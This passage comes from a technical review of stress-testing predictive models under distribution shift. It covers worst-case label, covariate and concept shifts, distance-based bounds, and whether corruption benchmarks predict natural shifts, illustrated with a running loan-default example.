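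An example shows how much each reason can contribute. Suppose ten classes are equally common and a model misclassifies 23% of one class and 3% of each of the others, so that its overall error is again 5%. At H = 0.2, the worst label shift raises the hard class from 10% to 32.4% of the data and the model's error to 9.5%. If the tester instead picks the direction of the label shift uniformly at random, 95% of draws give an error between 3.4% and 7.4%, and only about one in 5,000 exceeds 8.9%. Random sampling therefore misses about two points of possible error here. The restriction to label shift accounts for the other 14 points, from 9.5% to 23.8%.

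The tester doesn't need to sample label shifts to find the worst one. If e_k is the error rate in class k, the worst class frequencies give each class a weight proportional to

1/(μ − e_k)²

where μ is a number above the highest class error. As μ falls towards that error, the weight moves to the hardest class and the distance grows, so bisection finds the μ for the wanted distance. This works until all the weight is on the hardest class. It also works for any other division of the data into groups, such as regions or age bands, if the error rate within each group stays fixed.

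In the experiment with coloured digits, errors came close to the bound because of the experiment's design. The classifier made almost no errors on the original colours and failed on the reversed ones. If a classifier is always right on the original colours and always wrong on the reversed ones, its error on a mixture equals the share of reversed digits, 1 − γ. Since γ = (1 − H²)², that share is H²(2 − H²), which is the bound for a source error of zero. At H = 0.2, both are 7.84%. The experiment confirms that errors can reach the bound, but they would stay further below it with a less extreme model or mixture.

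Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, divide the data into groups by a protected attribute and the label, and allow only the proportions of these groups to change. They also require every value of the attribute to have the same class frequencies after the shift. Their bounds are tight in this setting and looser when the inputs within each group can change too.

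The fairness condition may rule out every shift within the chosen radius. Low-income borrowers in the lender's table default far more often than the others. If income were the protected attribute, the nearest distribution with equal default rates would be 0.149 away, so the method could certify nothing at a radius of 0.1.

Bounds based on the Wasserstein distance instead limit how far data points move. Weber and colleagues tested two of these bounds on small networks and simulated data. One quickly became useless as the shift grew, and both loosened as the networks became wider or deeper. These methods require a limit on how fast the loss can change as an input moves. That limit is hard to calculate for a large network, and there is no useful one for classification error. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) takes the same approach with sensitivity limits that a verification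 method can prove. Its guarantee assumes covariate shift, so it does not cover a change in default rates at a given income.

### Searching for the worst shift in chosen mechanisms

A tester can also specify which conditional distributions might change and search only over shifts in those. Thams and colleagues do this with the log-odds shifts introduced earlier. Each shift has a list of parameters, δ, with one for each log-odds that can change. They look for the δ that raises the loss most while its length (the square root of the sum of its squared parameters) stays below a limit.

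Searching with weighted data has two problems. The loss may have many local peaks as a function of δ, and weighted estimates vary most where the weights are extreme. They therefore approximate the loss near the source distribution:

loss(δ) ≈ loss(0) + δᵀg + ½ δᵀGδ

Here g holds the slopes and G the curvatures at δ = 0. If a single variable W shifts by the same amount everywhere, the slope is the average covariance between the loss and W among cases with the same values for the causes of W. In the hospital example, if the model errs more often on tested patients than on untested patients of the same age and health, ordering more tests will raise its loss. The tester can estimate g and G from source data without computing weights. Fast and reliable methods can then maximize the quadratic function within a ball.

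The approximation can be accurate, as it is for the lender's income shift. Low-income borrowers make up 40% of the table, and their error rate is five percentage points higher than other borrowers'. The slope is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.012, and the curvature is 0.0024. A shift of size H = 0.2 toward low-income borrowers adds 1.155 to the log-odds of their share. For this shift, the approximation predicts an error rate of 6.5%, and the exact rate is 6.4%.

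Thams and colleagues tested the search on generated pictures of faces. The attributes of each face, such as age, baldness and lipstick, came from a known causal model, and a generator drew a picture to match. A neural network then classified gender from the picture. The shift had 31 parameters, and its length could not exceed 2. They repeated the search on 100 validation sets and checked each result by generating new pictures from the shifted distribution:

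| | Search by approximation | Search by weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the shift | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy after the shift it found | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Accuracy it predicted for that shift | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| Average time | 0.01 seconds | 2.14 seconds |

The approximation found the more harmful shift in 96 of the 100 cases. The weighting search predicted a loss of nine points, but the true loss was about two. It apparently chose shifts whose estimated loss was high by chance, which is a risk with any search for a worst case on a limited sample.

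In one typical result, the share of bald people among older women rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92.4% to 86.8%. Both changes look modest, but the combined shift lowered accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same length.

However, shifts of equal length in log-odds can move the distribution by different distances. Adding 0.9 to the log-odds of baldness among older women moves the distribution within that group by a Hellinger distance of 0.08. A smaller change of 0.68 among older men moves their distribution by 0.12, because baldness is common in that group. Some of the 400 random shifts may therefore have been smaller in Hellinger distance than the worst one. A fairer comparison would rescale each random shift to the same Hellinger distance.

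The search covers only the attributes the tester listed and recorded. For example, it can change how often bald women appear in the pictures but not how the camera renders them. Thams and colleagues warn that if the listed shifts miss an important real change, the worst case the search finds will be too optimistic.

### The smallest shift that causes a given loss

A tester can choose an unacceptable loss and look for the smallest shift that causes it, instead of choosing a distance and looking for the highest loss. The lender might set the limit at a 6% error rate. A label shift reaches that limit at H = 0.12, when the default share falls to a third. A shift in the share of low-income borrowers reaches it at 0.14, and an unrestricted shift reaches it at just 0.016. If the limit is 10%, an unrestricted shift reaches it at 0.07, but the label and income shifts never do, because the error rate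 in every group is at most 8%.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes the s-value, a measure by Gupta and Rothenhäusler. It is exp(−KL) for the smallest shift that makes an estimated parameter zero, so a value near 1 means that a tiny shift could reverse the sign of a finding. Later work replaced the parameter with prediction error. The survey favors such measures over a worst case within a fixed distance because the tester doesn't have to choose the distance in advance, though the tester must instead choose what loss is unacceptable. A curve of the highest loss at each distance shows both the worst loss within a chosen distance and the smallest shift that produces a chosen loss.

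In *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) allow the shift to move data points as well as reweight them. The penalty for moving a point is θ₁ times its weight times the squared distance it moves. The penalty for changing its weight from 1 to w is θ₂ times a function such as w ln w − w + 1, whose average is the KL divergence. Labels can't change. The stability of a model is the lowest total penalty at which its average loss reaches the chosen threshold r.

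This search over all possible distributions can be reduced to a search for one number, h. For a given h, each row moves to the point where h · loss − θ₁ · (squared distance) is highest. If v is that highest value, the row receives a weight proportional to exp(v/θ₂). The tester adjusts h until the average loss is r. When θ₁ is infinite, the rows can't move, and the result is exponential tilting with the loss as the score.

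In that special case, with classification error as the loss, the measure again depends only on the error rate. Any model with 5% error reaches 10% error at a KL divergence of 0.021. The measure can distinguish equally accurate models only when rows can move, because it then reflects how close the correctly classified rows are to points that the model gets wrong. It also has the same problem as the Wasserstein distance, which is that its value depends on the units of each column.

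Blanchet and colleagues found that the ranking of two robust training methods depended on the kind of shift, even though the same procedure measured both kinds. They trained networks to predict income from Californian census data. Adversarial training, which moves the training rows to make them harder, gave the most stable network when the measure mainly allowed rows to move. A method that gives high-loss rows more weight did best when the measure mainly allowed reweighting. Both methods gave more stable networks than ordinary training throughout.

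The threshold in that comparison was an average log loss of 3.0, at which a model typically gives the true answer a probability of about 5%. Few lenders would keep using a model until its loss got that high. Networks that make less confident predictions have fewer very high losses, which may explain part of their advantage at such an extreme threshold. Results at several lower thresholds would be more useful.

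They also measured the stability of single features by letting only one column change, with a 40% error rate as the threshold. For income prediction, both a neural network and a logistic regression were highly sensitive to the column that marks American Indians. The network was 82% accurate overall but only 72% accurate on its worst racial group. Adversarial training on the American Indian column improved the worst group's accuracy more than adversarial training on all the racial columns. This is good evidence that the measure can locate a weakness, although the shift is artificial. The method treats inputs as continuous, so a yes-or-no column can take values in between that no real person would have.

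### Random, chosen and worst directions

Random shifts are easy to generate and require no theory of what might change, but they tend to be mild. This is partly because, when a shift can go in many independent directions, a random one is usually almost at right angles to the one that hurts the model most. The ten-class example and the 400 random shifts of face attributes both fit this pattern.

Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, propose a model in which random directions are the realistic ones. They suppose that many small, unrelated changes affect every part of a distribution, as when different teams repeat the same study. They divide the distribution into m equally likely pieces, multiply the probability of each piece by an independent random factor and rescale the total to 1. They prove that, for large m, the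 average of any quantity moves by a roughly normal amount with a standard deviation of

(c/√m) · σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the quantity under P, and c is the standard deviation of the random factors divided by their mean.

For the lender's error rate, σ is 0.218, and a c of about 0.6 gives a shift of H = 0.2. A random shift of this size would typically move the error rate by about 1.3 points with 100 pieces and by 0.4 points with 1,000. The worst shift of the same size moves it by 18.8 points. Even for random shifts, the Hellinger distance alone doesn't determine the typical harm, because shifts made of fewer, larger pieces tend to change the error rate more.

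Random shifts are therefore a reasonable model of many small disturbances, but a poor model of a recession, which pushes many borrowers in the same direction. For a change like that, the tester should choose the direction of the shift.

Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, choose a column and a new mean for it, then find the closest distribution with that mean. Under their squared version of the Wasserstein distance, this means adding the same constant to that column in every row. In an experiment on census records, they moved the mean of each column in 21 steps from its 5th to its 95th percentile. For a normally distributed column, the first and last steps are each shifts of H = 0.54.

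Monteiro and Loubes's curves show which columns drive a model's predictions. Increasing years of education, for example, raised the share of people whom the models classified as high earners. But the curves can't show whether the model gets worse, because the moved rows have no true labels, as Monteiro and Loubes acknowledge. Adding 20 years to everyone's age also gives a student the age of a middle-aged worker and leaves the rest of the record unchanged, although they describe such shifts as realistic and the data do keep their overall shape. Reweighting would keep each person's real record and label.

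Testing only one shift direction also risks picking the wrong one, so that the benchmark recommends methods that do poorly under other shifts. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) compared methods for predicting the activity of 28 genes, varying both the strength of the shift and the share of shift directions that had not occurred in training. When every direction had occurred in training, two methods that guard against shifts seen in training performed best. Once some directions were new, both did worse than ordinary least squares. A method designed for the worst case stayed relatively stable as the shift grew stronger.

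Averaging over several chosen shifts reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Navarro and colleagues give each driving model two robustness scores, one for quality and one for stability, each a plain average over their three benchmarks. A model's rank on either score therefore depends on which three shifts the designers included, and good results on two shifts can mask a severe failure on the third. The separate results deserve at least as much attention as the averages.

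A worst-case search finds the most harmful shift in the set it covers, but that shift may be implausible. For the lender, the unrestricted worst case multiplies the share of misclassified loans by 4.75 and leaves everything else in proportion. An economic change would produce this shift only if it affected loans according to whether the model misclassified them. Label shifts can also become extreme. In *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2020), the worst class distribution concentrated on a few hard classes even under a fairly tight limit. The paper treats performance on such distributions as a guide to the realistic worst case, but that depends on whether those classes could become so common together.

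*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) considers a shift whose direction is known but whose size isn't. A method that protects against every shift within the same distance may lose considerable accuracy if the real shift is far from the worst one. An overly harsh test does less harm than overly cautious training because it doesn't change the model's predictions, but it can still lead the lender to reject a good model.

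A shift that follows the model's mistakes is more plausible when people can respond to the model. Suppose dishonest applicants discover which applications the lender's model wrongly approves, and copy them. Undetected defaults make up 1% of the table. A shift of H = 0.2 that increases only these cases raises their share to 14% and the total error rate to 17.5%. No random label or income shift would reveal this danger.

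The lender could therefore use a different test for each threat. For the new district, it can shift the share of low-income borrowers and report the error at several distances. For a recession, it can search for the worst combination of log-odds changes that its economists consider possible. For fraud, it can calculate the worst case among undetected defaults. If it reports all three at H = 0.2, it should state the set of shifts beside each result, because the same distance allows an error of 6.4% in the first test and 17.5% in the last.

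## Do results on constructed shifts hold for natural ones?

Testers use constructed shifts to support an inference: a model that withstands a constructed shift of a given size will also withstand a natural shift of that size. If the lender's model loses little accuracy at a constructed H = 0.2, the lender hopes it will also lose little in the new district. This follows only under four conditions:

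- The same factor changes in both shifts, for example P(X) alone.
- It changes in a similar direction, since shifts of equal size can do very different amounts of harm.
- The constructed data have correct labels, which a generator may not supply.
- The tester measures both sizes with the same distance, on the same columns and with the same bins.

Failing the first condition alone can make a prediction badly wrong. For example, the crude rule that predicts default for low-income borrowers only is wrong for 30% of the original loans. The tester correctly expects the share of low-income borrowers to rise from 40% to 60%, reweights the loans and predicts an error rate of 28.3%. But if low-income borrowers in the new district default 60% of the time instead of 75%, the rule's actual error rate there is 37.3%. The prediction is nine points too low, even though the tester got the size and direction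 of the income shift exactly right. The joint Hellinger distance would barely help the tester detect the problem, because it is 0.16, compared with 0.14 for the incomes alone.

### New photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. The constructed shifts included adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to a picture calculated to fool a particular model, and 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur and simulated fog. The seven natural shifts used unaltered pictures. One was ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected by repeating the procedure used to create the original. Two others compared neighbouring frames of the same video. Wrong labels probably don't explain the models' drops in accuracy, because people had reviewed the labels and, in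 a separate experiment, humans did about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

Ranking models by their accuracy on shifted pictures would reward those that are more accurate everywhere. To avoid this, Taori and colleagues fitted a line through the models without special robustness training, which predicts accuracy on the shifted set from accuracy on the standard set. (They fitted it to the log-odds of the accuracies.) They then defined

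effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − accuracy predicted by the line

Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the original test set to 75% on the shifted set, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. If the line predicts shifted accuracies of 68% and 81%, their effective robustness is +7 and −5 points, although the second model is slightly more accurate on the shifted set.

The correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness to ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Results were similar for the other natural shifts. Taori and colleagues also cite Belinkov and Bisk, who found limited transfer between constructed and natural one-word substitutions in language models.

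The correlations are low partly because the models differed little in effective robustness. Among the more accurate models, the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was about two points, and noise can easily hide a relation when nearly every model lies that close to the line. The study is therefore better evidence that the robustness techniques of the time did not help with new photographs than that corruption tests can never predict robustness to natural shifts.

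Training on larger and more varied data was the only measure that helped with several natural shifts, and at best it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Training on random subsets of ImageNet, down to 1/32 of the images, left effective robustness unchanged. Friedman and Chowers likewise gained practically nothing from more images of the same kind. Many current vision models are trained on far larger and more varied collections than most of these 204 models were, so the correlations may differ for them.

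Adversarial training gave a more mixed result. Robustness to small pixel changes did transfer to the two video tests, where neighbouring frames also differ only slightly. Models trained this way had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on those tests. But they were less accurate on unshifted data, and on one of the video tests they were still 8.5 points less accurate on average than the same networks without adversarial training.

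In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, grouping those for which training on one also protects a model against the others. They measured how much accuracy 21 models lost under each corruption. The losses from two corruptions in the same category correlated at 0.67 on average, and those from different categories at 0.10. Results on one constructed shift are therefore a poor guide even to results on another constructed shift of a different kind.

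They also assembled thousands of random sets of corruptions and compared the average loss on each set with the losses on five natural test sets. Sets of six corruptions from two categories gave average correlations of 0.64 to 0.70, depending on the natural test set. Sets of six from all six categories gave 0.68 to 0.76, and sets of 18 from all six categories gave 0.71 to 0.80.

These figures look much better than 0.24, but they use the plain loss of accuracy. Strong models tend to lose less on every test, which creates a correlation even if no model is especially robust. Laugros and colleagues write that their models have comparable standard accuracies, but this is hard to believe because the models range from a small ResNet-18 to a large network pretrained on many more images. The advantage they report for varied corruptions is more credible, because they compared the sets of corruptions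 on the same models.

### Real weather

More recent work is more favourable to constructed shifts. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. They tested models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, on 15 artificial corruptions of those scenes and on real pictures taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. They scored each model by the overlap between its predicted regions and the true ones.

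| Constructed condition | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All adverse conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The results for single conditions don't support Agnihotri and colleagues' broad conclusion that researchers don't need to collect pictures in bad weather to compare models. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so a corruption's name, or its resemblance to the real condition, is a weak guide to how well it predicts performance in that condition. The poor result for night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, not darker.

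These correlations also use raw scores, so they have the same problem as those of Laugros and colleagues. A model that segments clear pictures well will probably do better in both simulated and real snow. It would be more useful to compare how well the corruption score and the clear-weather score each predict performance in real weather. If the clear-weather score predicts it just as well, the corruptions add nothing to the prediction. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, repeats the finding with the same design, so it isn't independent confirmation.

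All these studies choose corruptions by type and severity rather than by a measured distance, so they test whether robustness transfers at all, but not whether it transfers between shifts of equal size.

### What changes in natural tables

A picture usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so its correct label rarely changes. A table omits many causes of the outcome. If one of them changes, people with identical records start to have different outcomes, which is a concept shift.

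Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, estimated how much of the accuracy lost in natural shifts comes from concept shift. They used a method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which can be followed by hand for the crude rule in the new district:

1. Define a shared income distribution proportional to pq/(p + q), which gives weight only to incomes found in both populations. Here half of the shared distribution has a low income.
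2. Move from the old incomes to the shared ones, keeping the old default rates. The error rate falls from 30.0% to 29.2%.
3. Switch to the new default rates. The error rate rises to 36.7%.
4. Move from the shared incomes to the new ones. The error rate rises to 37.3%.

Concept shift (measured by step 3) raises the error rate by 7.5 points, and covariate shift (measured by steps 2 and 4 together) lowers it by 0.2. In a wide table, researchers have to estimate the density ratio and the new outcome rates, so the resulting percentages are approximate.

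Liu and colleagues applied the method to census and traffic data, comparing 169 pairs of places or years. Among the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, concept shift accounted for most of the loss in 80% of cases according to their introduction, and in 87.2% according to their main analysis. Because these figures cover only pairs with large accuracy drops, they don't show how common concept shift is among natural shifts in general.

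They also constructed a covariate shift from Californian income records by drawing a source table in which 80% of people were under 25 and a target table in which 20% were (H = 0.45). The table below compares this shift with six natural ones. The last column shows how well accuracy on the source predicts accuracy on the target across 22 methods with 200 settings each, where 1 is perfect prediction.

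| Shift | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift | R² of source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed: younger to older Californians, income | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |
| New York, 2010 to 2017, public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| California to Oregon, accident severity | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana, public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii, moving house | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
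| California to Puerto Rico, income | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| New York City to Bogotá, taxi journey time | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |

The constructed age shift and the move to Puerto Rico reduce accuracy by almost the same amount, but for different reasons. Reweighting Californians by age, or by any other recorded column, leaves P(Y|X) as it was in California, so it can't reproduce the change in P(Y|X) behind the loss in Puerto Rico.

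The division between concept and covariate shift depends on which columns the table has. Liu and colleagues noticed that the relationship between income and the other columns changed most among educated people in jobs that require communication, and suspected that language played a role. When they added a column for English proficiency, the loss in Puerto Rico fell from about ten points to about two. Much of the concept shift had become a covariate shift, which a tester could have constructed in advance by giving more weight to Californians who speak little English. The same column did not significantly improve results in South Dakota. Testers can therefore look for missing columns to make constructed covariate shifts cover more natural shifts, but they have to guess which columns will matter in each place.

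The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to 8 datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Concept shift was still the most common kind, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. This is a later version of the same study, so it broadens the evidence but isn't an independent check.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) seem to reach a different conclusion in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They tested 19 methods on 15 tasks, on which well-tuned tree models lost between 1.3 and 34.5 points of accuracy. The loss had a correlation of about 0.7 with the change in class frequencies and no clear relation to their measure of concept shift.

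The two results conflict less than they seem to. A concept shift usually changes the class frequencies too, as it did in the lender's first example, so a correlation with P(Y) doesn't show that these were label shifts. Methods designed for label shift also failed to remove the losses. The tasks also differ. Gardner and colleagues often held out a group such as one type of insurance or admission, so their rows are real but the researchers chose how to split them, whereas Liu and colleagues mostly compared whole states or cities.

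### Imitating a summary of the real data

A tester who knows something about the target can make the constructed shift resemble it. In a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts*, Deeva, Amerkhanova and Kropacheva tried this with meta-features, which are summary figures for a whole dataset. One example is the mutual information between the dataset's columns and the label, which measures how much the columns reveal about the label.

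One construction uses an evolutionary algorithm to search for a split of the source data that makes a chosen meta-feature differ as much as possible between the training and test parts while preserving the class balance. The other uses a similar algorithm to generate synthetic rows until their meta-features match those of the real target.

The next table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. IRM trains a model to use relations that hold across several environments, and DRO trains it for the worst case among nearby distributions. The split scores are the lowest that any of five meta-features produced. The synthetic data matched the meta-features mutual information and class concentration.

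| | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | IRM | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity: random split | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Electricity: meta-feature split | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Electricity: synthetic data | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Electricity: real target | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| California: random split | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| California: meta-feature split | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
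| California: synthetic data | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| California: real target | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

On the electricity data, even the harshest splits overestimated performance by 13 points on average, while the synthetic data were off by less than 3. On the California data, the synthetic data were no better than the splits. The splits overestimated performance by about 6 points on average, and the synthetic data underestimated it by about 7. Matching a third meta-feature increased the synthetic data's error to about 11 points.

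The splits were least accurate on a third dataset, about income. For logistic regression and IRM, the best of the five splits was still 30 points away from the real score. But on accident data, one of the splits matched the real scores of logistic regression and boosted trees almost exactly. Deeva and colleagues identified the closest split by comparing the splits' scores with the real ones, which a tester doesn't have in advance.

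The synthetic method has a similar limitation. Mutual information and class concentration describe how the columns relate to the label, so calculating them for the target requires labelled target data. A tester who has that data could test the model on it directly. The method is more useful if another bank will share summary figures but not its customers' records, or if the tester wants to try several guesses about the target.

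### Do rankings transfer?

A lender choosing between two models may only need to know which will be better in the new district, not their exact error rates there. The predicted ranking can still be correct even when every model does worse than predicted.

For natural images, standard accuracy already predicts how models rank under natural shifts. In four of Taori and colleagues' natural tests, it explained between 83% and nearly 100% of the variation in shifted accuracy among ordinary models. To be useful, a constructed test therefore has to predict the natural ranking better than standard accuracy does. The low correlations in effective robustness suggest that the corruption tests of 2020 added little.

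Results on tabular data are less consistent. Gardner and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy, but they pooled 15 tasks, and some tasks are easier than others both before and after a shift. Liu and colleagues looked at each shift separately and found that source accuracy predicted target accuracy well in the two cases where covariate shift caused most of the drop in accuracy, but much less well in the five where concept shift did. The ranking of methods also changed considerably from one shift to another.

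Concept shift can change which model is better, as the lender's loans show. On the old loans, the crude rule is wrong 30% of the time, and a blanket prediction of repayment is wrong 50% of the time. Suppose 60% of borrowers in the new district have low incomes, but only 45% of the low-income borrowers default. The rule is then wrong 46% of the time and the blanket prediction 40%. Reweighting the old loans by income could not have revealed this reversal, because under the old default rates the rule does at least as well as the blanket prediction at each income level.

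Error levels can carry over from synthetic to real shifts better than model rankings do. On the electricity data of Deeva and colleagues, DRO ranked second of four models on the real target and last on the synthetic data, although the average error of the synthetic scores was small. On the California data, IRM was the best model on the real target and the worst on synthetic data that matched three meta-features. Deeva and colleagues describe their synthetic results as strongly correlated with real performance. With two meta-features, the eight pairs of synthetic and real scores correlate at about 0.8, but mainly because every model did better on California than on electricity.

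*TabReliBench* (2026) gives similar evidence for tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on many tables to make predictions on new ones without the usual training. It describes 160 classification and 81 regression datasets by about 60 meta-features each. The meta-features helped to predict the models' average performance on a new dataset, but gave little information about which model does better. Matching a target dataset's summary figures may therefore reproduce its difficulty without reproducing the differences in performance between models.

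### What a natural shift can't provide

One advantage of constructed shifts, even if they don't resemble any particular natural shift, is that the tester knows the cause of a failure. Liu and colleagues needed estimated weights and a guess about language to explain the loss in Puerto Rico, but they knew the cause of the loss in their age shift because they had designed it. The cause determines the remedy. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* lists reweighting the existing data, adding a missing column and collecting new data as possible responses to different shifts. It tries out its diagnosis on both partly constructed and natural shifts.

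A constructed test can also refute a claim of robustness, though passing the test doesn't prove the claim. If someone claims that a method works at any class frequencies, a single failure at a possible set of frequencies disproves the claim, even if those frequencies have never occurred.

Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-testing Fairness Mitigation Techniques under Distribution Shift using Synthetic Data*, used constructed data to examine reweighing, which weights training rows to make a model's errors more equal between groups. From intensive-care records, they made 81 populations by varying the share of White patients and the share of deaths, each from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points. For each population, they alternately rescaled the rows and columns of a two-by-two table of race and death counts until both shares matched their targets. This preserves the odds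 ratio between race and death, and sampling within each of the four cells preserves the distribution of the other columns in that cell.

Reweighing produced fair models in most of these populations, where fair means that error rates differ by at most 0.1 between the groups. It failed in some, for example when 30% of patients died and most patients were White. On income records with equal numbers of men and women, it was worse than doing nothing when more than about 70% of people had low incomes. Natural data could not have been used to find the failures this way, because no hospital or census supplies 81 populations that differ only in two proportions.

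Two features of the design limit the result. Bhanot and colleagues drew rows with replacement before dividing them into training and test sets, so the same patient could appear in both. They also trained a new model on each population, so the experiment doesn't show how a model trained in one hospital performs in another.

Taori and colleagues warn against abandoning research on constructed shifts because of their findings. Adversarial examples are a security problem whether or not performance on them predicts performance on new photographs.

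### Calibrating to past changes

The lender can make its constructed shifts more realistic by measuring how much its own data have changed in the past. Suppose the 10,000 loans cover five years, with 2,000 loans a year and default shares of 46%, 49%, 50%, 48% and 57%. The largest year-to-year change has H = 0.064, well above the 0.011 or so that chance alone would typically produce. A label shift of that size raises the default share from 50% to 59%. The shift of H = 0.2 is about three times as large as the largest yearly change, so the lender should treat it as a stress test, not a forecast.

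Five years of data give only four yearly changes. If the next change comes from the same process, it has a one-in-five chance of being larger than all of them. The lender also needs to measure changes in P(X) and P(Y|X) separately, because past changes in income can't be used to decide how large a concept shift should be.

Calibration fixes the size, but the lender can also check whether its constructed shifts predict anything:

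1. Train several models on loans from the first four years, keeping some of those loans aside.
2. Reweight the loans kept aside so that their incomes match those of the fifth year.
3. Compare each model's error on the reweighted loans with its actual error in the fifth year.
4. Compare the order of the models in the two tests.

A large gap in step 3 shows that the reweighting left a lot out. If the constructed test would have ranked the models wrongly for the fifth year, the lender has little reason to trust its ranking for the sixth. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) proposes something similar on a larger scale. It trains a second model on synthetic datasets to predict a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data, and evaluates this second model by the average difference between predicted and true accuracy.

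Most tables allow such a check in principle. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) cites an argument that all tabular data have a time dimension, so researchers should train on earlier rows and test on later ones, especially in industry, where rows usually have dates.

However, a lender's past data are a better guide to next year than to a new place. In the study by Liu and colleagues, covariate shift was prominent only in the comparisons over time. Concept shift caused 13% of the loss in New York between 2010 and 2017, but between 60% and 100% of the loss in the five moves between places. A lender that calibrates its tests on ten years in one city may estimate the size of ordinary changes correctly but still be unprepared for the default rates in another district.

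A small amount of real data from the new place can help more than another constructed shift. Liu and colleagues found that three ways of choosing model settings with source data worked about equally well, while choosing them with target data worked substantially better, even with a small sample. The lender could approve a first batch of 300 loans in the new district and wait for the outcomes. That would measure an error rate of about 30% to within five points, precisely enough to reveal the nine-point mistake in the crude rule's prediction.
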